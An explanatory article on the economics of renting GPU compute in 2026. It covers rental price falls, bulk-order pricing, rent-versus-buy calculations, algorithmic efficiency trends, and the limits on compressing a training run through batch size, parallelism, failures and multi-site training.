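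By the end of the month, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews's *AI算力市場變天？* (2026), relaying that reporting, cited an executive at an inference company who said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 per cent in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs the start-up Featherless AI, had just agreed three- to five-year leases for B200s and B300s at up to 20 per cent below October's average.

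Short rentals became cheaper too, but by less. Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November, and SemiAnalysis saw a similar fall followed by a small recovery. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59 per cent of participants wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy. The participants at one event may not represent the market, but hardly anyone would have come to sell in March.

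财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) attributed the fall in Nvidia chip rental prices partly to a new US export-control order, which left a temporary surplus of chips in the American market. It also cited higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres, which had reduced AI companies' demand for chips.

Some of the surplus comes from customers who rented too much. Brokers told The Information that AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on servers they did not need (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). One well-known start-up was doing so despite earning tens of millions of dollars a month, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力* (2026). Another broker expected AI companies to rent out their clusters whenever they were not training a new model.

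For a buyer who wants a short burst of capacity, this kind of subletting could matter more than the fall in price. A cluster that is idle between two training runs already has its chips connected by a fast network, and its holder has good reason to sublet it for a week or two.

The fall may also be narrower than the headlines suggest. SemiAnalysis, Ornn and Silicon Data all said in early December that rents had stayed fairly stable, which would mean that the chips were poorly distributed rather than oversupplied. Their figures come mostly from neoclouds, so they are weak evidence about the hyperscalers. Elon Musk confirmed that SpaceX had cut its rates for small clusters but said that prices for large training clusters were still rising. He was talking about his own product, though his claim fits the other reports reasonably well. The cut applied only to small, short rentals, according to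 CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), and analysts at New Street Research thought SpaceX was merely bringing small customers' rates closer to those that Anthropic and Google already paid.

In early December 2026, a customer probably has a fair chance of renting tens or hundreds of recent chips within days. Renting a few thousand in one place is much less certain. The IceCube team measured how many chips were free on a given day, but these reports give only prices and anecdotes.

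### How a large order moves the price

A small customer can rent at the posted price, but a large one uses up the cheapest offers and then has to pay more. Providers cannot add chips quickly. IREN took about 14 months to turn an undeveloped site into a working cluster, and it presented that as fast. The supply for a short burst is therefore limited to idle chips and those that current tenants will give up for money.

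Suppose a buyer wants 2,000 H100s for 73 hours, or 146,000 GPU-hours. Four providers each have 500 free, at $3.00, $3.25, $3.75 and $4.50 per GPU-hour. Renting all 2,000 would cost $529,250, an average of $3.63 per GPU-hour. That is 21 per cent more than the $438,000 the buyer would budget based on the cheapest offer alone.

This assumes that the chips can be in four places. For a conventional training run, the buyer needs all 2,000 in one hall, from a provider that knows it has few competitors. If that provider charges $4.50 an hour for every chip, the bill is $657,000, which is 50% over budget. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why buyers are likely to pay a higher premium for a burst of training than for a burst of inference.

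How a shortage affects customers depends on how providers set prices. With posted on-demand prices, a large order exhausts the available capacity before the price rises. Prices for AWS's Capacity Blocks respond to demand, but its search tool returns the cheapest block that fits the request, and a customer who is flexible about size or dates can try other combinations. In negotiated deals, the seller asks for a higher price.

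The IceCube runs show how much haste can add to the price of computing. An exaFLOP-hour is one hour of computing at a theoretical speed of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. The first burst delivered about 0.73 exaFLOP-hours for an expected $120,000 to $150,000, or at least $160,000 per exaFLOP-hour. The February burst delivered just over one exaFLOP-hour for about $60,000, and the two-week expansion delivered 3.1 at about $19,000 each.

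No one reported that the clouds raised their prices during the first burst. The team paid more because it needed almost every GPU on offer, including old ones that cost as much per hour as far faster chips. When it had two weeks, it could limit itself to T4s and favour Microsoft's cloud, which had plenty of them at $2.90 a day. Prices may also have fallen between the runs, so haste may not explain the whole difference.

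Large customers often pay less per hour than small ones. ATLAS, for example, got three to four times as much computing from its flat fee as the same money would have bought at list price. But these discounts depend on commitment as well as size. IREN signed one five-year contract at $22 million per megawatt a year and a shorter one at over $40 million. If both were for GB300 chips, of which about 480 run on a megawatt, those rates are roughly $5.20 and $9.50 per GPU-hour. The contracts may differ in other ways, but the size of the gap suggests that the customer paid a large premium for the shorter term.

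### A newcomer's burst and the largest clusters

A newcomer here means a customer with money and a payment record but no existing contract and no contacts in senior management. The clearest upper limit for a newcomer is the 2,048 GPUs that AWS allows in Capacity Blocks. At the late-November price of $9.52 an hour for a B200, that many would cost about $470,000 a day. The customer would need to be lucky to find that many available, and might have to wait up to eight weeks for a start date.

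Adding other providers could raise the total to several thousand chips if the job can be split up, as many inference jobs can. Renting more than 2,000 chips in one place for training requires a negotiated contract. Moonshot's talks suggest that 8,000 is a realistic request, but Moonshot is an established company that wanted the chips for ongoing service to its users. IREN's entire operating capacity in the autumn was about 100 megawatts, enough for some 48,000 GB300s. A request for 8,000 would take up a sixth of that capacity, so it could hardly be met from idle machines.

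The largest AI companies rent far more accelerators. The SpaceX cluster that Anthropic has been renting contains about 50,000 H200s. Even with perfect scaling, 2,048 H200s would need more than three weeks to do what that cluster does in a day. Tencent, another Chinese company, has a deal with the cloud company Oracle to lease 100,000 GPUs in data centres in South-East Asia.

Anthropic's total rental from SpaceX is larger still. Sen reported that its payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. At $10 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 425,000 chips, or more if Anthropic's rate is lower. The chips may not all be in one place, and SpaceX may not have delivered all of them yet. The most chips that AWS lets one organisation book in blocks is about 0.5% of 425,000.

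Capacity on the scale of the largest clusters sometimes becomes available. SpaceX's contracts let Anthropic and Google cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period. SpaceX has been asking new tenants for roughly $5 an hour for each of the 50,000 H200s, or about $6 million a day for the whole cluster. A rich newcomer could afford a few days, but SpaceX would have little reason to choose them over a tenant staying a year or more.

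## How does hourly rental change what a budget can buy?

In principle, hourly rental lets a customer finish the same work sooner for the same money. In *Above the Clouds*, Armbrust, Fox and colleagues (2009) at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that 1,000 servers for one hour cost no more than one server for 1,000 hours, which they called "cost associativity". AWS charged 10 cents an hour for a small server at the time, so the bill was $100 either way.

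Renting 1,000 servers for one hour does the same work for the same money as renting one server for 1,000 hours only if three conditions hold. The hourly price must stay the same however many servers the customer takes, the job must divide perfectly, so that 1,000 servers finish it 1,000 times as fast, and starting the machines must cost nothing. Armbrust and colleagues acknowledged the first two conditions, noting that results arrive only as quickly as a program can scale. In 2009, a new AWS server took two to five minutes to start. A customer who pays for five idle minutes loses 8 per cent of a one-hour rental, but less than 0.01 per cent of a 1,000-hour one.

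Joe Weinman made the same argument in his book *Cloudonomics*. In *Free Time*, an extract published by O'Reilly, he compares two people who want to speed up a slow job. One buys 1,000 more servers and pays 1,000 times as much. The other rents them and gets the same speedup at no extra cost.

GPU rental in 2026 often lacks some of the three features that the Berkeley group considered new in cloud computing: apparently unlimited capacity, no commitment in advance, and payment for short periods of use. The group thought earlier services had failed because they lacked one or two of these. Intel's computing service of 2000–2001, for example, required a negotiated contract and a longer rental. A multi-year GPU contract with a large prepayment is more like Intel's service than the cloud of 2009. AWS's prepaid Capacity Blocks fall in between.

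### From dollars to FLOP

Dividing a budget by the hourly price gives the number of GPU-hours it can rent. Multiplying that by the work one chip does in an hour gives the total amount of computation:

total FLOP = (budget / price per GPU-hour) × chip speed × utilisation × 3,600

The chip speed is in FLOP per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

A customer who spends $1 million renting H100s at $3 an hour, close to the late-November price of $2.95, gets about 333,000 GPU-hours. An H100's top speed at 16-bit precision is 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, so at 40 per cent utilisation those hours provide 4.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

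The formula does not include the length of the rental, so the customer could rent 38 chips for a year, about 2,000 for a week or 14,000 for a day and get the same total FLOP. The rate would rise from 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP a day for the year-long rental to 4.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> for the one-day rental. Under laws that set compute thresholds in total FLOP, renting more chips for less time does not by itself bring a customer closer to the threshold.

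The total depends on the choice of chip. At the H200's late-November price of $6.88 an hour, $1 million would buy only 2.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, because the extra money goes toward memory rather than speed.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the computing time used to train several published models. The Chinese company MiniMax used 512 chips for three weeks, or about 258,000 GPU-hours, for the reinforcement learning stage of its M1 model, in which the model attempted tasks and learned from its scores. The budget of 333,000 GPU-hours would cover this, though MiniMax used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100-hours, more than six times the budget. Apertus-70B, an open model from Switzerland, took about 6 million hours on H200s.

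### How haste reduces the total

In practice, spending the same budget over a shorter rental usually buys less computation. The customer has to rent more chips at once, which raises the average price, and larger training clusters tend to run at lower utilisation. The customer also pays for every chip while engineers load the data and check that the machines work.

The table shows how these losses could add up for the $1 million budget. The prices and utilisation figures are assumptions, and each rental loses two hours to set-up.

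| $1 million of H100 time | One year | One week | One day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per GPU-hour | $3.00 | $3.30 | $3.90 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 38% | 30% |
| Number of chips | 38 | 1,800 | 10,700 |
| Total FLOP | 4.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| FLOP per day | 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 5.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

The week-long rental loses about 15 per cent of the total, and the one-day rental loses almost half. The two hours of set-up take 8 per cent of a day but hardly matter over a week. Shortening the rental from a week to a day makes the work about four times as fast, not seven times. On the same terms, doing the full 4.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in a day would cost about $1.9 million.

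Independent inference jobs avoid most of the fall in utilisation. If utilisation stayed at 40 per cent, the one-day rental would deliver 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The price premium would then account for most of the loss.

### Renting or buying

Suppose an H100 costs $40,000 to buy, including its share of the server and network, and another 50 cents an hour to power, house and maintain. These are round numbers for illustration, since large buyers negotiate their own prices. If renting the chip costs $3 an hour, owning it saves $2.50 for every hour of use, so the purchase pays for itself after 16,000 hours, or about 22 months of continuous use. At a purchase price of $30,000, it would take about 16 months.

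The result depends heavily on how much the chip is used. If the owner needs it only half the time but pays for housing and upkeep throughout, the $40,000 chip takes four and a half years to pay for itself. That is close to the five or six years over which many owners write off a chip.

Buying makes little sense for a single week of work. Renting one H100 for a week costs $504, so the $40,000 that buys one chip would rent 79 for a week. With $1 million, a customer can buy 25 chips or rent almost 2,000 for a week, which provides about 333,000 GPU-hours. The 25 chips would need 18 months to provide as many, but the customer would still own them afterward and pay only for upkeep.

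A buyer could also sell the chips at the end of the week. But if they sold for just 5 per cent less than they cost, the buyer would lose $2,000 per chip, four times the week's rent.

In another extract, O'Reilly's *If Clouds Are More Expensive*, Weinman gives a general rule for choosing between renting and owning. An owner has to buy enough machines for the busiest moment, while a renter pays only for the machines in use. If P is the peak number of machines, A is the average number, and renting costs U times as much per hour as owning, then renting is cheaper when U is less than P/A. His example is a car that costs $200 a day to rent, 20 times the daily cost of owning one. Someone who needs a car one day a month has a peak of one car and an average of one-thirtieth, so P/A is 30 and renting is cheaper because U is only 20.

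Applying the rule to GPUs requires the hourly cost of owning one. Latent Space calculated in 2024 that a new H100 would lose money at rents below $1.65 an hour, which gives a rough figure. At a rent of $3, U is then about 1.8. A team that needs 1,000 chips for four weeks a year and none otherwise has a peak 13 times its average, so it should clearly rent. A company that keeps its chips busy more than 55 per cent of the time should own them. Server prices have risen since 2024, which makes owning somewhat less attractive than this estimate suggests.

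Renting was often cheaper than owning for ordinary web services. Armbrust, Fox and colleagues (2010), in *A View of Cloud Computing*, reported that the peak load of many services was two to ten times the average, and that data centres used only 5 to 20 per cent of their servers' capacity on average. In their example, a service needs 500 servers at noon, 100 at midnight and 300 on average. If it owned 500 servers, it would pay for 12,000 server-hours a day and use 7,200, so renting is cheaper as long as it costs less than 1.7 times as much per server-hour as owning. At the H100's ratio of 1.8, owning would be slightly cheaper for this service.

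Such a company can do better by both owning and renting machines. In this example, it could own the 100 machines it needs around the clock and rent the rest. Weinman also recommends a mix when demand is too steady for renting everything to save money.

An AI company that serves users day and night and trains new models between releases has fairly steady demand for compute. Large laboratories therefore sign contracts for several years, which give them much of the cost advantage of owning the hardware without having to buy it. In March 2026, when SemiAnalysis put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour, $1 million would have bought about 425,000 GPU-hours, 28 per cent more than at $3. The discount helps only customers who can use those hours.

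Renting lets a company meet surges in demand that it could not have planned for. When the video start-up Animoto made its service available through Facebook, it went from 50 servers to 3,500 in three days, according to Armbrust and colleagues. No sensible owner would have bought that many in advance. Because Animoto rented, it had enough machines during the surge and was not left with too many afterwards.

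Weinman's rule assumes that the customer can always rent enough machines for the peak. In a shortage like that of early 2026, part of the value of a long contract is knowing that the chips will be available. Owners and long-term renters can also rent out idle machines, as some AI start-ups have been doing, which lowers the cost of having too many. Both points make owning or signing a long contract more attractive than the rule suggests.

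### How fast does software stretch the budget?

A customer who waits may get more effective compute for the same money, depending on how much training methods improve and how rents change in the meantime. Researchers disagree widely about how fast the methods are improving.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates and found that AI models become about 2.5 times more compute-efficient each year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate is that the inference compute open-weight models need to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Because that estimate relies on a small number of models over a short period, Tadepalli combined it with three estimates based on training, which lowered the figure.

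*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found faster progress in algorithms. It put 179 models on a single scale of ability using results from 38 benchmarks. It then used families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single method, to see how much ability rises with training compute alone. Leading models improved by more than their extra compute could explain, and the paper attributed the rest to better algorithms.

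This calculation showed the compute needed for a given level of ability falling sixfold per year. The result is sensitive to how much improvement is attributed to extra compute, because the rest is attributed to better algorithms. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range of uncertainty runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

Other summaries give similarly wide ranges. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of two to six a year, based on a 2024 study, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three to 60.

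The progress most relevant to a newcomer is probably the kind that every developer can use. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses data on 809 models to try to separate improvements shared across the industry from the advantages of particular developers. Between 2022–23 and 2024–25, shared improvements cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the annual reduction was roughly a factor of 3.5.

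Developers differed even more, with some up to 61 times as efficient as small developers. This suggests that a newcomer without their methods would get far less from the same amount of compute. These advantages mattered most for smaller models. Among the best-performing models, the amount of training compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance.

Customers with small budgets may also gain less from new methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. They removed individual innovations from small models to measure what each contributed. At small scales, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year, even after including innovations they had not tested themselves.

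Most of the remaining gains came from methods that help more as compute grows. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the tests, it needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The largest models tested had under 30 million parameters, though, and $1 million can train one with tens of billions. The warning therefore applies more to cheap experiments than to a $1 million burst of compute.

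A factor of about 2.5 a year seems a reasonable planning figure for a newcomer. It is Tadepalli's central estimate, falls within the range of most others, and is somewhat below the shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found. But it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

### When does waiting pay?

A fixed budget will buy more effective compute later if the efficiency of methods grows faster than the rent for a given amount of arithmetic. If methods become 2.5 times as efficient in a year, the rent would have to rise by 150 per cent to cancel the gain. Rents fell from 2023 to late 2025, so lower rents and better methods both increased what a renter could get by waiting.

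In 2026 rents rose fast enough to change what a budget could buy for some chips. According to the Andreessen Horowitz figures, the H100's rent rose 35 per cent between January and early October, and the B200's rose 120 per cent. The table shows how much effective compute a dollar bought in October compared with January.

| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over nine months | Effective compute per dollar, H100 | Effective compute per dollar, B200 |
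|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.36 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2.5 times | 1.99 | 1.47 | 0.90 |
| 6 times | 3.83 | 2.84 | 1.74 |

At the central rate, someone who waited to rent H100s gained almost 50 per cent, while someone who waited to rent B200s lost 10 per cent. At the slowest rate, someone who waited to rent H100s gained nothing. Waiting was a gamble on price, because a customer in January could not have known whether rents would rise or fall, or by how much.

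Renting by the hour also lets a team delay training without finishing later. Suppose a team needs a model in a year's time. It could rent 38 H100s now and train for the whole year, or wait 51 weeks and rent 1,800 for the last one. The late burst loses about 15 per cent of its physical compute because it is rushed, as in the earlier example, but it uses methods that are almost a year newer. If the efficiency of training methods grows 2.5 times a year, the burst delivers about 2.1 times as much effective compute as the slow run.

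This is the strongest economic argument for a burst, but it has weaknesses. A team doing the slow run could adopt some of the new methods along the way. Its rent may also be fixed, while a team doing a late burst has to pay the market price. If the H100's rent kept rising at its 2026 pace for a full year, the advantage would shrink from 2.1 to about 1.4. If chips were sold out in the final week, a team that had waited couldn't run the burst at all.

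Waiting is also less attractive to anyone trying to keep up with the leading companies, which spend more every year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year from better chips, higher spending and better algorithms combined. If a fixed budget gains only the 2.5-fold improvement from algorithms, it buys more effective compute than it did a year earlier, but only a quarter as much relative to the leaders. Waiting still helps a customer who just wants a model with a particular ability.

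### What a rental bill leaves out

Renting chips for one training run often costs much less than producing the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days with every chip running. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million.

The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used the model's published design to estimate that training would take 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly six times the computation in the $1 million example, and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. The price is more out of date than the hours. At $3 an hour, the same run would cost $8.4 million, and at the $4.50 that Nebius has charged for H100s since October, it would cost $12.5 million.

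The $2 rent was hypothetical, as heise online's *DeepSeek* noted, and the resulting figure was probably only a small part of the total bill. Buying 2,048 chips at the $40,000 assumed above would cost $82 million. An owner can use the chips for other work afterwards, so the full price shouldn't be counted as the cost of one model. But a buyer needs the whole sum in advance, while a renter needs only the rent, provided that someone will lease 2,048 connected chips for two months.

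DeepSeek said that its figure left out earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. This earlier work can take more compute than the final run. Experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Salaries and data collection add further costs.

Expertise is harder to price than chip time. The Interconnects newsletter article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that only three to five other AI laboratories had done well at the kind of engineering DeepSeek used to get so much out of its chips. A newcomer who rented the same chips for the same 57 days would probably get a worse model.

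Trial runs are also harder to fit into a burst. Researchers need to see the results of one experiment before they design the next, so the work takes months and suits a small, steady supply of chips. A newcomer who spends half of a $1 million budget on trials has at most 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP left for the final run. Skipping the trials is risky, because even experienced developers get very uneven results. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A customer who spends the whole budget on one burst can't afford a second attempt if the first goes badly.

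## How far can a training run be compressed by renting more chips?

More chips make a training run shorter, but each doubling helps less than the one before, and eventually extra chips only add to the bill. The $1 million run described above would probably fit into nine days at little extra cost. Finishing it in one day would strain the training method, multiply the time lost to hardware failures and require more chips than a newcomer could find.

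### Amdahl's law

Many chips can share some parts of a job but not others. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the resulting speedup. If a share p of the work divides among the chips, and s times as many chips work on it, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a run takes 100 hours on 1,000 chips. The chips share the work for 95 of those hours and spend the other five waiting for something that more chips can't speed up. With 2,000 chips, the shared part takes 47.5 hours and the whole run takes 52.5, so doubling the chips makes the run 1.9 times as fast. With 10,000 chips, the run takes 14.5 hours, but the customer pays for 145,000 GPU-hours instead of 100,000. Adding more chips would shorten the run further, but never below five hours.

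The law assumes a job of fixed size. A developer could instead use extra chips to train a larger model in the same time, and most of the added work could be split efficiently among them. The law also assumes that the indivisible part takes the same time however many chips are used, but coordinating more chips often takes longer.

Training steps have to happen in order, because each one starts from the parameters the previous one produced. A customer with more chips can therefore shorten a run either by processing more data in each step, so that the run needs fewer steps, or by finishing each step sooner.

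### Why larger batches stop helping

A batch is the set of training examples that the chips process in one step, usually counted in tokens. The chips use it to estimate the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters to reduce the model's error, or loss. A small batch gives a noisy estimate because its few examples may not be typical. Doubling a small batch improves the estimate so much that training needs about half as many steps. Once batches are very large, any two of them give nearly the same gradient, so doubling again doubles the arithmetic for almost no benefit.

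*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) expresses this trade-off in a formula. S is the number of steps needed to reach a given performance, and E is the number of examples processed in those steps. S<sub>min</sub> is the fewest steps possible, using very large batches, and E<sub>min</sub> is the fewest examples possible, using small ones.

(S / S<sub>min</sub> − 1) × (E / E<sub>min</sub> − 1) = 1

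The critical batch size is E<sub>min</sub> / S<sub>min</sub>. At that size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data.

| Batch size relative to critical | Steps relative to minimum | Data relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 11 | 1.1 |
| Half | 3 | 1.5 |
| Equal | 2 | 2 |
| Double | 1.5 | 3 |
| Ten times | 1.1 | 11 |

If a customer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, each step takes about the same time, so the number of steps determines how long the run lasts and the amount of data determines the bill. Increasing the batch from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size makes the run 5.5 times as fast and 1.8 times as expensive. Another tenfold increase makes the run only 1.8 times faster still, and 5.5 times as expensive.

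Finding the critical size from this formula requires many training runs, so McCandlish and colleagues proposed a shortcut, the gradient noise scale, which compares how much the gradient varies between examples with the size of the gradient itself. In their tests, it predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. Those batches ranged from tens of thousands of images in image recognition to millions of time steps for software that played the video game Dota 2.

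### How newer measurements changed the estimate

The shortcut proved unreliable for language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical size directly on two open models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They took saved copies from different points in training, continued each with several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. The critical size was near zero at the start, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated the critical size by several orders of magnitude.

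This pattern suggests starting with a small batch and enlarging it during the run. Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch twice while training the smaller model, and reached a slightly lower loss than the original run with 43 per cent fewer steps. A customer who can add chips during a run could start with a quarter of them and rent the rest later, instead of paying for chips that the early steps can't use well.

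The formula itself has held up better. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and found that it fitted their results reasonably well, except at very small batch sizes. They also found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of training data and hardly depends on model size. A small model trained on a lot of data can therefore suit a team in a hurry, because each step is quick and many chips can share it.

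An earlier fit by Zhang and colleagues, which Bergsma and colleagues quote, gives a rough estimate of the batch size that requires 20 per cent more data than the minimum. The estimate is 22.91 × D<sup>0.47</sup> tokens, where D is the number of training tokens, or about 10 million tokens when D is a trillion. The fit comes from a model of only 302 million parameters, so applying it to a much larger run is a long extrapolation.

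The fit may also somewhat underestimate how large a batch can usefully be. For 10.4 billion tokens it gives a batch of about 1.2 million tokens, but *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that raising the batch from 256,000 to 2 million tokens on that much data changed the best loss by no more than 0.004. Much larger increases do raise the loss. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a 610-million-parameter model on a fixed amount of data, its loss was 2.563 with 252 text sequences per batch, 2.592 with 1,008 and 2.891 with 8,064.

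The limit also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the parameters. Most developers have used AdamW. *Muon* (2025) found that a newer optimiser, also called Muon, needed 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, and that this advantage held or grew as batches got larger. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Muon and another new optimiser, SOAP, still trained efficiently with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse.

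That is six times the plateau that Merrill and colleagues measured, but the result may not carry over to every model. Khona and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters, in which each expert processes only a small part of the batch. If the model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, the average expert processes one thirty-second of the tokens. The researchers also work for Nvidia, which benefits if customers can use larger clusters.

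A newcomer can't look up the right batch size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that it depends on the task, the optimiser, the tuning and the quality the developer wants. Knowing the critical batch size also doesn't determine how large each change to the parameters should be. A team has to find these settings in trial runs before it rents the full cluster.

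### How fast can one step be?

A team that can't enlarge the batch can still spread it over more chips. If every server holds a full copy of the model, each server has to receive about two numbers per parameter in each step to combine its gradient with the others'. For the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, that is 280 gigabytes, which takes 0.7 seconds to transfer over AWS's 3,200-gigabit connection. Adding servers reduces the time each one spends on arithmetic but not the transfer time.

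Engineers can reduce the traffic by splitting the model as well as the data. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. Later groups must wait for earlier ones, so engineers reduce the waiting by dividing the batch into pieces that follow each other through the pipeline. With eight groups and eight pieces, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle 47 per cent of the time. Using 64 pieces cuts that to 10 per cent, but a small batch may not divide into that many.

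Splitting the work too finely also makes each chip spend more time waiting for data from its memory. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, so it needs large blocks of numbers to stay busy. Each chip's block gets smaller as more chips share a calculation.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled how these effects combine. They estimated that the largest three-month run on H100s with good utilisation is about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Beyond that size, doubling the number of chips makes the run only about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast.

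In the model, training runs hit an absolute limit at about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. Sending a message between chips takes about a microsecond, and even a tiny matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds on an A100. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allowed nine microseconds for each multiplication that has to wait for the one before. These delays hardly matter in current training, where a single multiplication takes one to ten milliseconds, but they would in a run with so many chips that the arithmetic took almost no time.

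Both limits are proportional to the square of the time available. With a tenth of the time, the largest trainable model is a tenth of the size and needs a tenth of the data, so training it takes a hundredth of the computation. The limit for good utilisation is therefore about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for a nine-day run and 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a one-day run. The one-day figure is slightly below the estimated 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that DeepSeek used for V3.

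Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge that these estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or even 100. They assumed that chips never fail, which makes the limits too high, and that a batch contains 4 million tokens, which now looks too low. Batch size is the most important uncertainty because the limits rise with its square. A batch of 17 million tokens would raise them about 18-fold. If the 100-million-token result holds more widely, they would rise more than 600-fold.

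### Failures, saved copies and set-up

Compressing a run does not change the number of chip failures, which depends on total chip time. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run of 333,000 GPU-hours will have about 38 failures whether it lasts three months or a day. In conventional training, however, each failure stops every chip, and a shorter run has more chips idle during each stop.

Teams limit the damage from failures by regularly saving a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after a failure. If a save takes time c and failures are an average of M apart, the best interval between saves is about √(2cM), and the share of time lost to saving and repeating work is about √(2c/M). With ten times as many chips, failures come ten times as often, so this share roughly triples and the share lost to restarting rises tenfold.

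Better software can reduce these losses. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, simulated a cluster of 150,000 chips, each failing once a year. The cluster did useful work 72 per cent of the time with conventional training, and 88 per cent if it could drop failed machines and continue without them. Dividing it into eight groups that trained independently raised this to 98 per cent. The simulation assumed that the system could reorganise itself within tens of seconds, which a newcomer's software might not manage.

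A short run loses a larger share of its time to set-up and leaves less time to deal with faulty machines. A customer with a year-long contract can find and replace them in the first few weeks, but one who rents for a day has to find them before the run starts or lose time to them during it.

Interruptible chips make all this worse. In the first IceCube burst, providers took back about 2 per cent of the machines in just over three hours. At that rate, a cluster of 200 servers would lose one about every 45 minutes, and one of 1,700 would lose one every five or six minutes. AWS's two-minute warning might be long enough to save the model, but conventional training would still have to restart after each loss, so the larger cluster would hardly make progress.

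### Can the chips be in different data centres?

A customer who can't find enough chips at one site could rent them at several, if the training method needs little communication. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing only the total change in its parameters. A second optimiser combines these changes, and the result is sent back to each site. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that the sites can go hundreds of steps between exchanges and tolerate delays of several seconds. It also cautions that most researchers had compared only the loss and rarely tested how well the finished models performed tasks.

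The Google team's newer version partly fills that gap. It divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step while training continues, so traffic is steady and no group has to wait for a slow or failed one. With eight groups, models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters did about as well as conventionally trained ones. The 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 per cent on text tests, compared with 70.1 per cent for conventional training, and its training used about a hundredth of the network traffic.

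The team's method, Decoupled DiLoCo, may also work between distant sites. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the method trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and matched training in one data centre. This account is second-hand, and the Google paper's own comparisons stop at 9 billion parameters. The team found that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, but applying that finding to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be a big extrapolation.

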